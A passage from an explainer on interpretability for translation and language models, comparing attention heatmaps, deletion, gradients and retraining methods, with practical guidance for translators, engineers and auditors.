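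Long answers pose the same difficulty as the English half of a translation, because each new word depends on the model's earlier words as well as the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the generated text instead of linking the answer directly to the prompt. To test the graphs, the researchers removed prompt sentences in order of importance and measured the output's probability. The graphs did better in all 40 comparisons on two 8-billion-parameter models, by 11% on average. This suggests that a translation tool should also score the English words.

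Another approach trains the model to report its own sources. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a language model receives a question with some outside text, then answers and states which texts it relied on. Leaving out a text that influenced the answer counts as an omission, and listing one that had no influence counts as a false attribution. A model that always or never lists the text scores 0.50, the same as guessing. This is a training method, but its standard is influence on the answer, which a tester can check from outside the model.

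Some research on the inner workings of networks has also become more practical. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's move towards safety-related tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A heatmap should likewise help with a task that the developer can test.

### The two routes compared

| | Faithfulness loss, then attention weights | Post-hoc method on the existing model | REGEX: retraining, then a post-hoc method |
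|---|---|---|---|
| Model explained | A retrained one | The one that users have | A retrained one |
| Cost | Fine-tuning for every new version, then almost nothing per sentence | No training, extra computation for every explanation | 2.1 times the training time, plus the post-hoc method |
| Access needed | Weights and training data | Outputs alone for deletion, weights for gradients and relevance propagation | Weights and training data |
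| Effect on quality | BLEU rose slightly in two small experiments | None | F1 changed by −0.8 to +1.8 points |
| What a good result establishes | Output words usually change under the alterations tested | For deletion, the effect of that removal on that model | Highlighted words matter more, for most post-hoc methods |
| How it fails | The decoder reacts to abnormal vectors, or the encoder moves information between positions | Odd inputs, repeated information, disagreement between methods | Some post-hoc methods get worse |

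Deletion takes less computation than it might seem. For a 20-word source sentence, the tester needs 21 runs of the model, and each run gives new probabilities for every word of the translation. Gradients need a separate backward pass for each output word, so a 20-word translation takes 20. Integrated gradients with 300 steps, the number that He and colleagues used, takes 6,000 gradient calculations. That might be too much for a service that explains every sentence it translates, and attention has an advantage there once the model has been trained.

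For most purposes, deletion on the existing model is the better first choice because it explains the right model and has the best results in the proxy test.

### Which method for which user

A translator checking one sentence mostly wants to know where a doubtful word came from. The tool should remove or replace each source word in turn and highlight those that most reduce the doubtful word's probability. If none of them makes much difference, the model has probably predicted the word from the English it had already produced, or the sentence contains the information twice, and the translator should check the passage against the source by hand. If the software offers only attention heatmaps from an ordinary model, they are a reasonable guide for nouns and numbers, but not for "of" or for where the sentence ends. Integrated gradients can suggest which source words the model left out, but with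 an F1 of about 0.34, they can't replace reading the source.

An engineer debugging a model should start with the model that has the fault, because retraining might remove the fault by accident or replace it with a different one, and the engineer would learn little about the original. Deleting words can also help explain why a model chose one word over another. If the model produced "decade" where "century" was right, the engineer can remove each source word and English word in turn and see which removals change the log-odds between the two. When a model stops too early, the engineer can delete the untranslated part of the source. If the probability of stopping hardly changes, that part had little effect on the model's decision to stop.

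The faithfulness loss makes sense for an engineer when the attention weights are part of the product, for instance when the software displays them to customers or uses them to copy names from the source. The published method covers only models with a single attention layer. The engineer would need to run the checks for abnormal vectors and moved information on the retrained model, and ship that exact model. For a Transformer, the extra layer of Zenkel and colleagues is more practical for placing formatting tags or highlights on the matching words.

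An auditor without training access can't use the faithfulness loss and may not have the weights either, but can still remove or replace parts of the input through an ordinary interface. If the interface returns token probabilities, the auditor can calculate deletion scores from them. Otherwise, the auditor has to compare repeated outputs with and without the passage. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores whole sentences for closed models and tests the scores by prompting with only the selected sentences and then without them. Removing the sentences had a limited effect with every method, because language models can produce plausible text from what they learned in training. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage.

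If a developer offers attention heatmaps as evidence, the auditor should ask whether the heatmaps come from the deployed model or from a version retrained to produce them. If the model names its own sources, the auditor can change a source it named and one it did not, and see which change affects the answer. The auditor should replace a number or date in each source rather than delete it, and should not tell the developer beforehand which passages will change.
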